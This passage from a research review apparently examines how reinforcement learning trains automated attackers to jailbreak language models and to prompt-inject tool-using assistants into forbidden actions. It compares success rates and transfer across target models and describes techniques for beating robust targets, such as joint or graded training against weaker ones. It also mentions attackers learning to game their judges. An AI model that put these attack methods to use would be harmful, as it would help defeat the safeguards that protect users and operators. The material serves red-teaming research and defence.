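GRPO already favours rare successes, so it isn't obvious why the multiplication is needed. When one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so the success has as much weight as the seven failures together. Yin, Geng and colleagues argue that a success reveals a specific weakness, while a failure offers little guidance on how to succeed. In the lemon game, knowing that one question failed still leaves thousands of others to try. On one prompt-injection benchmark, their attacker succeeded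 in 95% of its attempts against GPT-5 nano, compared with 11% for plain GRPO. But multiplying the advantage of successes has no effect if there are none. When Yin, Jin and colleagues trained the same system directly against two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, it never succeeded.

### Partial credit

Finer scoring is one way to get a signal from failures. If the judge could award only 0 or 1, and "lemonade" didn't count, all four lemon attempts would have scored zero. Graded scores separate outright refusals from answers that came close.

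Liu, Kemik and colleagues give partial credit to some failed attempts on systems with a filter in front of the model. They score a refusal from the model slightly higher than a message blocked by the filter, because otherwise the attacker would get no credit for learning to pass the filter. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramer, 2026) deals with prompt injection, which often requires the target to use one particular tool with exactly the right details. Random attempts almost never achieve this, so the system scores attempts against one another, which allows one failure to rank above another.

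Partial credit assumes that partial success can lead to full success. A chatbot that says "a citrus fruit" may be one question away from saying "lemon", or it may have learned to stop there. In the second case, the attacker would just get better at eliciting "a citrus fruit".

Training can also score the attack prompt itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues have a judge assess whether each prompt stays true to the objective, follows the assigned strategy and makes sense. Several faults in untrained attackers' prompts, such as remarks addressed to the person who set the task, are visible without the target's response, so a prompt score can correct them even while the target refuses every attempt.

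Extra scores may explain how Qwen3.5-9B, which almost never succeeded before training, could learn at all. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it a further score for written reasoning that was concise, committed to the task and kept to the objective. That score started near zero, because the model kept reasoning its way out of doing the task, and rose after about ten training steps. The explanation is plausible, but their ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) cover the joint training of attackers and targets, so they don't show whether this attacker would have learned without the extra scores.

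Nellessen and Kachman rewarded their attacker for success and also had a judge score how coherent its approach was, regardless of the outcome. When they removed the coherence score, the trained attacker's success on held-out tasks fell from 67.0% to 58.5%, still far above the untrained attacker's 1.7%.

When a judge scores the prompts, the attacker may learn to write prompts that fit the judge's criteria for a good attack, even if they don't work on the target. It may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

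### Easier targets

Another remedy is to include a target that the attacker can already beat sometimes. When Wen and colleagues trained an attacker on an easy target, a Llama model, and then moved it to a harder one, GPT-4o, it still earned almost no reward. They noticed, however, that partway through training on an easy model, the attacker occasionally found an approach that also worked on a robust one.

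RL-Hammer therefore trains on an easy target and a robust one together from the start. Each attempt goes to both targets and earns the full reward if it beats both, part of the reward if it beats one, and nothing otherwise. For example, with a careless lemon chatbot and a cautious one, two of four early attempts may beat the careless chatbot while the cautious one refuses all four. With equal weights, the rewards are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which give advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, so the attacker can still learn. Later, one attempt may beat both chatbots, giving rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 and advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training then reinforces only the attempt that beat both chatbots and no longer those that beat just the careless one.

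An attacker trained only against Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in none of 100 test cases against GPT-4o, while one trained against both models succeeded in 98. Training against a robust target alone kept rewards close to zero throughout, and an all-or-nothing reward led to slower learning and weaker attacks than partial credit. Nellessen and Kachman used a variant in which both targets were the same model, but only the harder version had instructions to be vigilant about security. Using the same model makes attacks that work on one version more likely to work on the other.

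Joint training depends on some such overlap. Yin, Jin and colleagues tried RL-Hammer against GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra on a benchmark of 560 prompt-injection cases, and it failed on every case, with ten attempts at each. Training against a sequence of increasingly robust targets worked better. An attacker that trained first against a small OpenAI model and then against Luna succeeded against Luna in 87.5% of cases within ten attempts. When they replaced the first target with a different small model, the figure was 1.4%. An attacker that went straight from the small model to Terra succeeded against Terra in 1.6% of cases, and training against Luna in between raised this to 45.0%.

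Yin, Jin and colleagues conclude that ordering targets from weak to strong works only if, after each stage, the attacker already succeeds occasionally against the next target. Otherwise it gets the same run of zero rewards as before. This also explains the earlier failure with GPT-4o, where the step from the Llama model was too large. Their comparison is a little unfair to RL-Hammer, though, because they paired the new models with Llama 3.1 8B, which is far weaker. The comparison doesn't show that joint training would fail with a better-chosen pairing.

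### Credit within a conversation

When an attack spans several messages, it is harder to tell which ones helped. If the attacker sends five messages and gets one score at the end, training gives all five the same credit, including any that nearly ruined the attempt. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead score the target's reply to every message and treat each message as a separate training example, so a message that draws a refusal receives almost no reward even if the conversation eventually succeeds.

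*DeepSeekMath* found that scoring each step of a solution worked better than scoring only the final answer, which gives the general idea some support. In that method, though, a step's advantage includes the scores of later steps, so a good opening gets credit for what it makes possible. Scoring each reply on its own could undervalue preparation. In the lemon game, "I'm baking for a friend, can you help?" draws nothing forbidden, but it may make the next question seem natural. Bullwinkel and colleagues partly compensate by basing the prompt score on the messages as a series, including how well they build on one another.

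### Why several scores need separate treatment

An attacker can be trained on two scores, one for the target's reply and one for its own prompt. The GDPO method, introduced by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) in *GDPO*, normalises each score separately by computing an advantage for each, and then adds the advantages. If the scores were added first and the GRPO formula applied to the total, the score with the wider spread would dominate. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, gives this reason for using the method, and Bullwinkel's group uses it too.

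Suppose that four attempts at "lemon" get the following scores, and that both scores count equally.

| Attempt | Reply score | Prompt score | Advantage if the scores are added first | Advantage if each score is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.90 | +0.42 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.51 | −1.58 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.90 | +0.42 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.30 | +0.73 |

Only the fourth attempt got anything out of the chatbot. Adding the scores before normalising them gives it a negative advantage, because the prompt scores differ by 0.4 and the reply scores by only 0.2. Training would then discourage that attempt and favour two well-written prompts that achieved nothing. Normalising each score before adding them gives the fourth attempt the highest advantage. GDPO also rescales the results across the whole batch, which keeps the advantages from growing as researchers add more scores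 but doesn't change their order here.

Adding the rewards for different criteria before normalising them can also erase differences between groups. Liu, Dong and colleagues give the example of a group of two attempts, each judged on two yes-or-no criteria. If one attempt fails both, the other gets the same advantage whether it meets one criterion or both. If each criterion's reward is normalised separately, meeting both gives twice the advantage of meeting one.

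GDPO outperformed ordinary GRPO in tests on tool use, mathematics and programming. The evidence from red teaming is weaker. When Bullwinkel and colleagues removed GDPO, they measured the safety of targets trained alongside the attacker, not the attacker's strength. Average safety got worse, but results varied a good deal among the three runs.

Separate normalisation doesn't stop a model from concentrating on whichever score is easiest to raise. Wen and colleagues saw this when they gave RL-Hammer a small extra reward for putting its prompt in the required format. The attacker learned the format at the expense of the attack, so they switched to rewarding only attempts that both succeeded and used the right format. Liu, Dong and colleagues recommend this approach generally, giving the easier reward only once the harder one reaches a set level. Against a strong target, however, the attacker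 rarely succeeds at first, so this approach again leaves it with little reward to learn from. A prompt score is useful early in training because the attacker can earn it without succeeding.

### What the attacker keeps

PAIR and TAP keep the results of their attempts at "lemon" in the attacker's prompt, so the search starts again when the tester moves on to "cinnamon", unless someone copies the record across. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker's weights, and the update carries over to later searches. If training on "lemon" made indirect questions more likely, the attacker is also more likely to ask them in its first attempt at "cinnamon".

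Training against one target can also help against the next. The attacker that Yin, Jin and colleagues had trained against Terra succeeded in 35.5% of cases within ten attempts against Muse Spark 1.2, a Meta model it hadn't been trained on, compared with 0.2% for the same attacker before any training. Further training against Muse Spark raised the figure to 82.3%. The researchers didn't need a new sequence of easier targets because, after the earlier training, the attacker already succeeded often enough to learn from.

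A prompting system can also carry lessons from one objective to the next, as Li and colleagues' system does with its stored rules. And some of what training puts into the weights would fit in a short text. Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer often settled on the same opening and closing sentences whatever the objective, and they note that a tester could reuse those sentences without running the attacker. The reinforcement learning attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) learns in both ways, using earlier scores to propose new prompts while GRPO updates its weights.

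If this account of training is right, a trained attacker should do better than an untrained one on objectives it never practised, even on its first attempt, before any feedback. The gain should be large where the untrained attacker occasionally succeeded, and small where it never did, unless training included partial credit or an easier target. The gain should also shrink against models the attacker wasn't trained against, because the best strategy varies between targets. In-context feedback should compare best with training when the tester has a single objective and plenty of attempts, because a trained attacker then has no later objectives on which to use what it learned.

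It is less clear whether a trained attacker keeps its advantage as the number of attempts grows. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved the answer a model gave most often across several attempts, but not the chance that at least one attempt was right. Training seemed to make the model produce correct answers more reliably without enabling it to solve new problems. If the same is true of attackers, an untrained one should catch up when given enough attempts. The results of Yin, Jin and colleagues suggest that this could take a very large number. Their untrained attacker failed in all 5,600 of its attempts against GPT-6 Luna, while the one trained against Terra succeeded in 21.4% of its attempts. But 5,600 failures can't rule out a success rate of one in ten thousand.

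## How much does training raise success rates, and against which models?

Four studies test whether training helps an attacker with objectives it has never practised, and three of them also test how far the gain carries over to new targets. Each study counts successes differently, so a rate of 67% in one can't be compared with a rate of 80% in another.

Bullwinkel and colleagues call their method AdvGRPO. They trained three attackers against GPT-4.1 on part of AdvBench, then tested them on the rest of AdvBench and on HarmBench, which they did not use in training. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of objectives on which the attack succeeded, using either one message or a conversation of up to five.

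Nellessen and Kachman trained their attacker, Slingshot, from Qwen2.5-7B to persuade an assistant with software tools, Qwen 2.5 32B, to take forbidden actions. Training raised its success rate on 41 held-out tasks from 1.7% to 67.0% of attempts. The starting figure is low partly because the researchers chose tasks at which the untrained attacker almost always failed.

In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to write a whole series of messages before seeing any of the target's replies. They compared it with existing attacks that need no training, giving each method one attempt at each objective. Most of the existing attacks used different attacker models, so the comparison is between whole systems and doesn't isolate the effect of training.

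Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AUTO-RT*, trained a model to write strategies instead of attack prompts. A second model with fixed weights applied each strategy to each objective. In their few-shot prompting baseline, the same kind of model wrote strategies after seeing four examples. The ASR is the average success rate of a method's 100 best strategies on HarmBench objectives not used in training.

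In the table below, an asterisk marks a target that the attacker trained against. The baseline for AdvGRPO is the same model before training, with the same strategy instructions. For Slingshot, the baseline is the better of the two untrained prompts against that target, and for SEMA it is the best attack that needed no training. All figures except Slingshot's are for HarmBench.

| Attacker | Target | Baseline | After training | What the ASR counts |
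|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGRPO, Qwen2.5-7B, one message | GPT-4.1* | 29.0% | 69.5% | Objectives |
| AdvGRPO, Qwen2.5-7B, up to five messages | GPT-4.1* | 37.0% | 84.5% | Objectives |
| AdvGRPO, Qwen2.5-14B, one message | GPT-4.1* | 33.0% | 79.5% | Objectives |
| AdvGRPO, Qwen2.5-14B, up to five messages | GPT-4.1* | 60.0% | 91.0% | Objectives |
| AdvGRPO, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, one message | GPT-4.1* | 0.5% | 71.0% | Objectives |
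| AdvGRPO, Qwen2.5-14B, up to five messages | Phi-4-mini | Not reported | 82.0% | Objectives |
| AdvGRPO, Qwen2.5-14B, up to five messages | Llama 3.1 8B | Not reported | 88.5% | Objectives |
| AdvGRPO, Qwen2.5-14B, up to five messages | Gemma 2 9B | Not reported | 86.0% | Objectives |
| SEMA, Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B* | 34.0% | 70.6% | Objectives |
| SEMA, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 62.3% | 79.8% | Objectives |
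| SEMA, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | 45.9% | 76.7% | Objectives |
| SEMA, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-oss-20B | 35.2% | 39.0% | Objectives |
| Slingshot | Qwen 2.5 32B* | 1.7% | 67.0% | Attempts |
| Slingshot | DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 57.8% | Attempts |
| Slingshot | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 56.0% | Attempts |
| Slingshot | Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.2% | 45.4% | Attempts |
| Slingshot | Meta SecAlign 8B | 20.0% | 39.2% | Attempts |
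| Slingshot | Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.1% | 19.3% | Attempts |
| Slingshot | Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.4% | 14.4% | Attempts |
| Slingshot | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 11.5% | Attempts |
| Slingshot | Llama 3.1 70B | 2.1% | 5.6% | Attempts |
| Slingshot | Llama 4 Maverick | 3.3% | 1.0% | Attempts |
| Slingshot | GPT-5 Nano | 2.6% | 0.3% | Attempts |
| Slingshot | Claude 3 Haiku | 1.2% | 0.0% | Attempts |
| Auto-RT, Vicuna 7B | 16 open models, average* | 21.3% | 38.4% | Objectives, averaged over 100 strategies |
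| Auto-RT, Vicuna 7B | Llama 3 70B* | 5.5% | 14.9% | Objectives, averaged over 100 strategies |
| Auto-RT, Vicuna 7B | Qwen 2.5 72B* | 3.5% | 14.5% | Objectives, averaged over 100 strategies |

### Gains against the training target

AdvGRPO raised success on HarmBench by between 31 and 70.5 percentage points, and the gain depended mostly on the attacker's success rate before training. With a single message, Qwen3.5-9B went from succeeding on 0.5% of objectives to 71.0%, Qwen2.5-7B from 29.0% to 69.5%, and a third attacker from 33.0% to 79.5%. The three finished much closer together than they started. Qwen3.5-9B typically refused to write attacks before training and ended up about level with Qwen2.5-7B, so a large part of its gain presumably came from no longer refusing.

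In AdvGRPO, the untrained Qwen2.5-14B attacker succeeded 33.0% of the time with a single message and 60.0% when it could read the target's replies and write again. Training raised the single-message rate to 79.5% and the conversational rate to 91.0%. The 58-point difference between the lowest and highest rates therefore reflects both training and conversation, and conversation alone gave the untrained model 27 of those points.

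Conversing with the target instead of sending a single message raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate only from 29.0% to 37.0% before training, but from 69.5% to 84.5% afterwards. The smaller model may have needed training before it could use the target's replies. However, the conversational attackers were trained starting from the single-message ones, so they also had more training. The trained 7B attacker beat the untrained 14B one both with a single message and in conversation, so training raised success rates more than doubling the model's size did.

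These gains are far too large to be due to chance. The HarmBench percentages all fall on whole or half points, which fits a test of 200 objectives, and a result from a test that size could easily be off by four to seven points. Smaller differences between trained attackers are less reliable. For example, a 14B single-message attacker succeeded in 83.9% of its AdvBench attempts in a side experiment with eight attempts at each objective, but the main results give 79.1%.

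SEMA succeeded 70.6% of the time against the model it was trained to attack, compared with 34.0% for the best untrained attack. Feng and colleagues also trained two variants of the same attacker model without online reinforcement learning. One learned only from its successful attempts, by supervised fine-tuning, and the other learned from pairs of successful and failed attempts, by direct preference optimization. Against Llama 3.1 8B, they reached 20.8% and 17.6% respectively, only a few points above the 15.7% for making the harmful request directly. Perez and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2022. These comparisons may exaggerate the gains, because researchers seldom tune a baseline as carefully as their own method.

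Auto-RT shows that reinforcement learning alone doesn't reliably beat prompting. In Liu, Zhou and colleagues' tests on 16 open models, plain reinforcement learning had an average success rate of 21.8%, compared with 21.3% for few-shot prompting, which did better against nine of the models. The full system adds two techniques. Before querying the target, it discards any strategy that repeats earlier ones or changes the objective. It also gives part of the reward for beating a deliberately weakened copy of the target. The first technique alone raised the average to 24.7%, the second alone to 29.2%, and the two together to 38.4%.

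The weakened copy is another form of the easier target that Wen and colleagues used. Against Gemma 2 2B, few-shot prompting succeeded 5.6% of the time, plain reinforcement learning 6.2%, and the full system 48.2%. Against Gemma 2 9B, plain reinforcement learning reached 44.9%, and the extra techniques added nothing. These results fit the earlier account of sparse reward, since plain reinforcement learning presumably found enough early successes against the 9B model to learn from.

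The full Auto-RT system had a higher success rate than few-shot prompting against 15 of the 16 models. The exception was R2D2, which its developers had trained specifically to withstand automated attacks. Few-shot prompting succeeded against it 27.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Auto-RT.

Four examples are a weak baseline, however, and the same study reports stronger ones. AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, averaged 55.2%, well above Auto-RT. A fixed collection of jailbreaks circulated online averaged 37.4%, almost the same as Auto-RT. Both rely on jailbreaks already known to work, so they don't show what an attacker can discover by itself. But a developer who only wanted the highest success rate against these 16 models would have done better with AutoDAN.

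The study's scoring method may also favour Auto-RT. Each method could produce up to 9,000 strategies, but by the paper's definition only the 100 with the highest success rates on the test objectives count. Selecting strategies this way raises every method's score, but it helps a method whose strategies vary widely in quality more than one whose strategies are all mediocre. Auto-RT's success rates did vary more than those of plain reinforcement learning.

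### What the choice of tasks does to Slingshot's result

Nellessen and Kachman began with 575 tasks and had the untrained attacker attempt each one 100 times. For the test set, they kept tasks where the attacker succeeded at least once but in no more than 6% of attempts, and where the target refused in more than 80% of the failed attempts. The 70 training tasks were easier, and the untrained attacker succeeded in between 6% and 20% of attempts on them.

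Slingshot's baseline success rate of 1.7% comes from tasks selected because the untrained attacker rarely succeeded at them. The rate therefore reflects the selection as much as the attacker's ability, and it doesn't estimate how an untrained attacker does on tool-use tasks in general. The trained attacker's 67.0% is about 39 times as high, but that ratio has little meaning because the baseline is low partly by selection.

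The 67.0% itself is more informative, since the researchers did not select tasks by how the trained attacker performed. Their filter was also sensible, because they wanted tasks on which refusal was the obstacle, and a failure that occurs because the target can't use the software isn't evidence about its safety.

The filter also removed every task on which the untrained attacker never succeeded, so the result shows that training can make rare successes common, but not whether it can produce success where there was none. The held-out test tasks may also closely resemble some of the training tasks. The researchers wrote a smaller set of scenarios by hand and expanded it by changing details, such as asking for a passport number instead of a social security number, so variants of one scenario could have ended up in both sets.

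Slingshot's success rate, which averaged 67%, also varied widely between tasks. An attacker with a 67% chance on every task would almost certainly succeed within ten attempts, but Slingshot's Pass@10 was 80.4%, so it failed all ten attempts on about a fifth of the tasks. On the tasks it could do, it needed only 1.3 attempts on average. The untrained attacker's Pass@10 was 15.0%.

### Models the attacker had not trained against

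The success rate of AdvGRPO's conversational 14B attacker dropped little against new targets. It succeeded on 82% to 93% of AdvBench and HarmBench objectives against Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, compared with 90% to 91% against GPT-4.1. The single-message version's success rate dropped more, from 79.5% on HarmBench against GPT-4.1 to between 61.0% and 68.5% against the new targets. The reasoning attacker's HarmBench success rate fell from 71.0% to 49.5% against Gemma.

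Bullwinkel and colleagues did not run the untrained attackers against these three models, so their results show that the trained attacker works on them but not how much training contributed. Feng and colleagues found that direct requests succeeded on 15.7% of HarmBench objectives against Llama 3.1 8B, so that model has some resistance. But the untrained Qwen2.5-14B reached 60.0% against GPT-4.1 in conversation, and it might well have done respectably against these models too. All three are also small open models, so results on them are little evidence of transfer to the best-defended commercial ones.

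SEMA succeeded more often against two OpenAI models it had never trained against than against its training target, Llama 3.1 8B. On HarmBench, it achieved 79.8% of objectives against GPT-4.1-mini and 76.7% against GPT-4o, compared with 70.6% against Llama. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the gradual escalation procedure Crescendo reached 47.8%, 32 points below SEMA, and a hand-designed attack called Jigsaw Puzzle reached 62.3%, 17.5 points below. Jigsaw Puzzle reached only 3.1% against GPT-4o, however.

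On HarmBench, SEMA's lead over Crescendo nearly disappeared against GPT-oss-20B, the most resistant model in the study. SEMA succeeded on 39.0% of objectives and Crescendo on 35.2%, and under a stricter judge both scored 15.1%. Crescendo was also at a disadvantage because it couldn't adapt to the model it was attacking. It wrote its messages in conversation with GPT-4.1-mini, and the researchers then replayed them to GPT-oss-20B. On AdvBench, SEMA led clearly, 57.7% to 40.2%, but it had trained on four-fifths of those objectives.

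Feng and colleagues also report a transfer rate that counts only attacks that had already worked on another model. Of SEMA's successful HarmBench attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, 87.6% also worked on GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 81.5% of Crescendo's. The two methods look almost equal by this measure because it excludes attacks that failed on Llama 3.1 8B, where SEMA had about twice as many successes. The measure also favors Crescendo because its messages came from conversations with GPT-4.1-mini.

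Slingshot transferred much less evenly. Compared with the better untrained prompt, training raised the success rate by 31.7 points against DeepSeek V3.1 and by 15 to 19 points against Meta SecAlign 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gain against Gemini depends a good deal on the baseline. It is 15.3 points over the plain prompt, which succeeded in 40.7% of attempts, but would be 27.7 points over the prompt with advice on strategy.

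Training made the attacker worse against three models. The trained attacker, Slingshot, succeeded in 1.0% of attempts against Llama 4 Maverick, 0.3% against GPT-5 Nano and none against Claude 3 Haiku, while the untrained attacker succeeded in between 1.2% and 3.3%. These differences are small, but an attacker that succeeds in 67% of attempts against one model can fail almost every time against another.

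AdvGRPO's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B was 88.5% and Slingshot's was 11.5%, though neither had trained on that model. AdvGRPO could send up to five messages for each objective, and it succeeded if the target wrote something harmful. Slingshot's rate is per attempt, with a single message to a target instructed to be vigilant about security, and only the exact forbidden action counted as success. Whether trained attacks transfer to Llama therefore depends heavily on what the attacker has to achieve.

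### Does reading the replies help an attacker transfer?

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran SEMA's released attackers on their own test objectives. On HarmBench, AdvGRPO's conversational 14B attacker had a 91.0% success rate against GPT-4.1, compared with 84.5% for SEMA's 14B attacker. That comparison favours AdvGRPO, because it was trained against GPT-4.1 and SEMA was not. But AdvGRPO also led by 9 to 10.5 points on the three other targets, including Llama 3.1 8B, which SEMA was trained against.

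The ranking was different on AdvBench, where SEMA was slightly ahead against GPT-4.1, by 92.5% to 90.0%, and also led against Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 9B. Bullwinkel and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that their method generalizes better to unfamiliar objectives, because both attackers had trained on AdvBench and neither on HarmBench. SEMA may also have had an advantage on AdvBench because it trained on a random 80% of the objectives. Unless the two groups used the same split, that 80% probably included most of the objectives in the Bullwinkel group's test. This may not have mattered much, since Feng and colleagues found similar success rates on AdvBench objectives that were used in training and those that were not.

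According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, AdvGRPO generalizes better than SEMA because it reads the target's replies and can adjust, while SEMA plans its messages in advance. In the lemon game, an attacker that sees the answer "a citrus fruit" can ask which one, but an attacker with a fixed script moves to its next line regardless. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the finding that AdvGRPO's conversational attacker kept more of its success on new targets than its single-message attacker did. But the two systems also differ in their training targets, their instructions and the scores used to train them, and no one has tested the effect of access to replies alone.

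Results from SEMA's smallest attacker suggest that following a fixed plan doesn't lower success rates much. The 3B attacker succeeded on 80.5% of HarmBench objectives against GPT-4.1, without having trained against that model or having access to its replies. AdvGRPO's 14B attacker, trained directly against GPT-4.1, reached 79.5% with a single message.

### Why is transfer so uneven?

Nellessen and Kachman suggest that models share weaknesses when their developers used similar methods and data for safety training. On this view, Slingshot worked on DeepSeek V3.1 because DeepSeek's safety training resembled Qwen's. This is a guess, since they did not compare the training data of any two models, and their results give it mixed support. Qwen 2.5 14B and 72B come from the same family as the training target and should resemble it most closely, but Slingshot succeeded against them in only 19.3% and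 14.4% of attempts, far less often than against DeepSeek or Gemini. Training raised the success rate by 17.2 percentage points against Qwen 2.5 14B, slightly more than the 15.3 points against Gemini, but by only 5.0 points against Qwen 2.5 72B.

Meta SecAlign 8B also fits this explanation poorly. It is Llama 3.1 8B with further training to resist prompt injection, so it inherits Llama's safety training, but Slingshot succeeded in 39.2% of attempts against it, compared with 11.5% against the original. Nellessen and Kachman propose that training against one kind of attack weakened the model's more general caution. However, SecAlign's defense relies on keeping untrusted text in a separate part of the input, and they tested it without that separation. The untrained attacker also did far better against SecAlign than against the original, with a best result of 20.0% compared with 0.6%, so SecAlign's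 weakness was not specific to what Slingshot had learned.

Slingshot did best against models that were already vulnerable. The untrained attacker succeeded at least 20% of the time against four of the eleven new targets, and after training Slingshot exceeded 35% against those same four. It stayed below 20% against the other seven. Much of the variation in Slingshot's results therefore existed before training, which is why a transfer result is hard to interpret without an untrained baseline. Baseline vulnerability doesn't explain all of the variation, though. Qwen 2.5 14B and GPT-5 Nano had almost the same baseline, but after training Slingshot's success rate rose to 19.3% against Qwen and fell to 0.3% against GPT-5 Nano.

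Slingshot may sometimes have done worse after training because of the style it learned. Training settled on short, command-like messages rather than the elaborate persuasion Nellessen and Kachman expected. An attacker that always uses one approach will do very well against models vulnerable to it and very badly against models that detect it, whereas an untrained attacker varies more and occasionally succeeds by chance. GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku refused Slingshot in 99.0% and 99.5% of attempts, up from 61.6% and 69.9% for the untrained attacker with the advised prompt, as we would expect if both models detected the style. The result for Llama 4 Maverick must have a different explanation, because it refused only 30.1% of Slingshot's attempts. In more than two-thirds of them, it neither refused nor took the forbidden action, so the attack seems to have failed mostly for reasons other than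 the model's safety training.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) offer the best-tested account of transfer in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, although they mostly studied a fixed set of known jailbreaks instead of trained attackers. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, collecting ten replies to each prompt from each model. They measured a prompt's strength on one model by the average score of its ten replies, and counted it as a success on another model if at least one of its ten replies there scored 0.5 or higher out of 1.

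Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts to measure how alike two models were. For each prompt, they found the 100 others closest to it in each model's internal representation, then checked how much the two lists overlapped. Two models are similar by this measure if they group the same prompts together. For example, both might place a question about lemon cake near one about lemonade, or both might place it near other questions about baking.

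A prompt's strength on one model was always a good guide to whether it would succeed on another when the two models were among the most similar, but only sometimes when they were less similar. The relationship was tighter when both models had at least 14 billion parameters.

A correlation like this could have some other cause, such as shared safety data, so the researchers also changed the similarity directly. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests only. The imitator's internal representation became more like the original's, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then transferred better to the original. This held both for known jailbreaks and for new ones optimised against the imitator. The imitator never saw how the original responded to harmful requests, so it couldn't have copied the original's refusals,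 which makes shared safety data a less convincing explanation here.

It is harder to say what this means for Slingshot, because nobody has measured how similar its targets are to Qwen 2.5 32B. The main measure also concerns which jailbreaks work on a second model, not how many. If only one prompt in a thousand works on a model, those could still be exactly the prompts that were strongest on other models, so high similarity is compatible with a very low success rate.

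The choice of training target may also affect success rates. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that they chose GPT-4.1 because a relatively strong target produced more transferable attacks, but they give no figures for the alternatives. Feng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen attacker in separate runs against Llama 3.2 3B and the more robust Llama 3.1 8B. Average success on HarmBench across three test models was 54.5% after training against the 3B model and 73.2% after training against the 8B model. With a Llama attacker of the same size, the averages were 53.0% and 65.8%.

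Llama 3.1 8B was one of the three test models, so part of the rise comes from training against a model used in the test. For the Qwen attacker, that can't plausibly explain the whole rise. If success against the other two models had stayed the same, the attacker trained on the weaker target would have scored only about 14% against Llama 3.1 8B, less than direct requests achieved. Some of the improvement must therefore have carried over to models it had not trained against. But the runs against the stronger target also made more attempts at each objective during training, and the study doesn't separate the effect of the extra attempts from the effect of the stronger target.

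## Does the trained attacker win by learning or by making more attempts?

An attacker can also look more skilled in a test because it gets more attempts. One that gets a chatbot to say the word "lemon" once in fifty attempts on average will usually succeed at least once in a hundred. A rival with only one attempt will look much worse, even if it writes better prompts.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison had given one method far more attempts than its rival. The first method succeeded on 89% of objectives and had 392 replies from the target in which to find a success, while the second succeeded on 31% and had only one. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. They also sent harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness of the replies turned up. For 83% of the requests,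 at least one reply counted as a success. The study that supplied the requests had tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, and the best scored 88% and many others below 60%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the judges differed and some of the requests were barely harmful, but anyone who claims that a method beats simple repetition should still test the two against each other.

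The number of attempts can also change which method looks best. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested five conversational attacks twice, first with their original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target, then with at most ten exchanges and no fresh starts. Against Llama 3 8B, X-Teaming, which can start again with a new plan, led Crescendo, which escalates gradually, by 76.6% to 61.0% in the first test. In the second, Crescendo led by 57.9% to 45.3%. The order also reversed against GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, but not against GPT-5.

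A fair test of training therefore has to give the untrained attacker as many attempts as the trained one and report more than an average success rate.

### What an average success rate hides

If each attempt at an objective succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula assumes that every task is equally hard when it is applied to an average success rate. For the untrained attacker that Nellessen and Kachman tested, it predicts a Pass@10 of 15.8% from a success rate of 1.7%, close to the 15.0% they measured. For Slingshot, it predicts more than 99.9% from a rate of 67.0%, far above the measured 80.4%.

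The selected tasks were all about equally hard for the untrained attacker, but their difficulty varied widely for Slingshot. It averaged 1.3 attempts on the tasks it solved at all. If it had solved even one task only once or twice in a hundred attempts, that average would have been about 2.5 or more, so there can't have been any such task. The figures are consistent with Slingshot solving 33 of the 41 tasks almost every time within ten attempts and never solving the other eight in a hundred.

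When choosing the test set, the researchers dropped any task the untrained attacker never solved, so it had solved all eight of those tasks at least once. This comparison favours the untrained attacker, because one lucky success was enough to get a task included. But it still suggests that training made some rare successes routine and lost others. The mathematics results in *DeepSeekMath* also suggested that training improved reliability more than it expanded the range of problems the model could solve.

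In Slingshot's tests against Llama 3.1 70B, the trained attacker succeeded in 5.6% of attempts and the untrained one in 2.1%. Within ten attempts, however, the trained attacker solved 13.4% of tasks and the untrained one 14.4%. The differences are small and the confidence intervals overlap, but a tester with ten attempts per task would have had no clear reason to prefer the trained attacker.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains how success grows with repeated attempts. On any one problem, the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Progress across a whole set of problems is much slower if many of them have a tiny chance of success, because the easy ones are soon solved and the rest may need thousands of attempts. Suppose two attackers each succeed in 10% of their attempts across twenty forbidden words. If the first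 has a 10% chance on every word, ten attempts at each should yield about 13 words. If the second always succeeds on "lemon" and "cinnamon" and never on the others, it will get only those two words however many attempts it makes.

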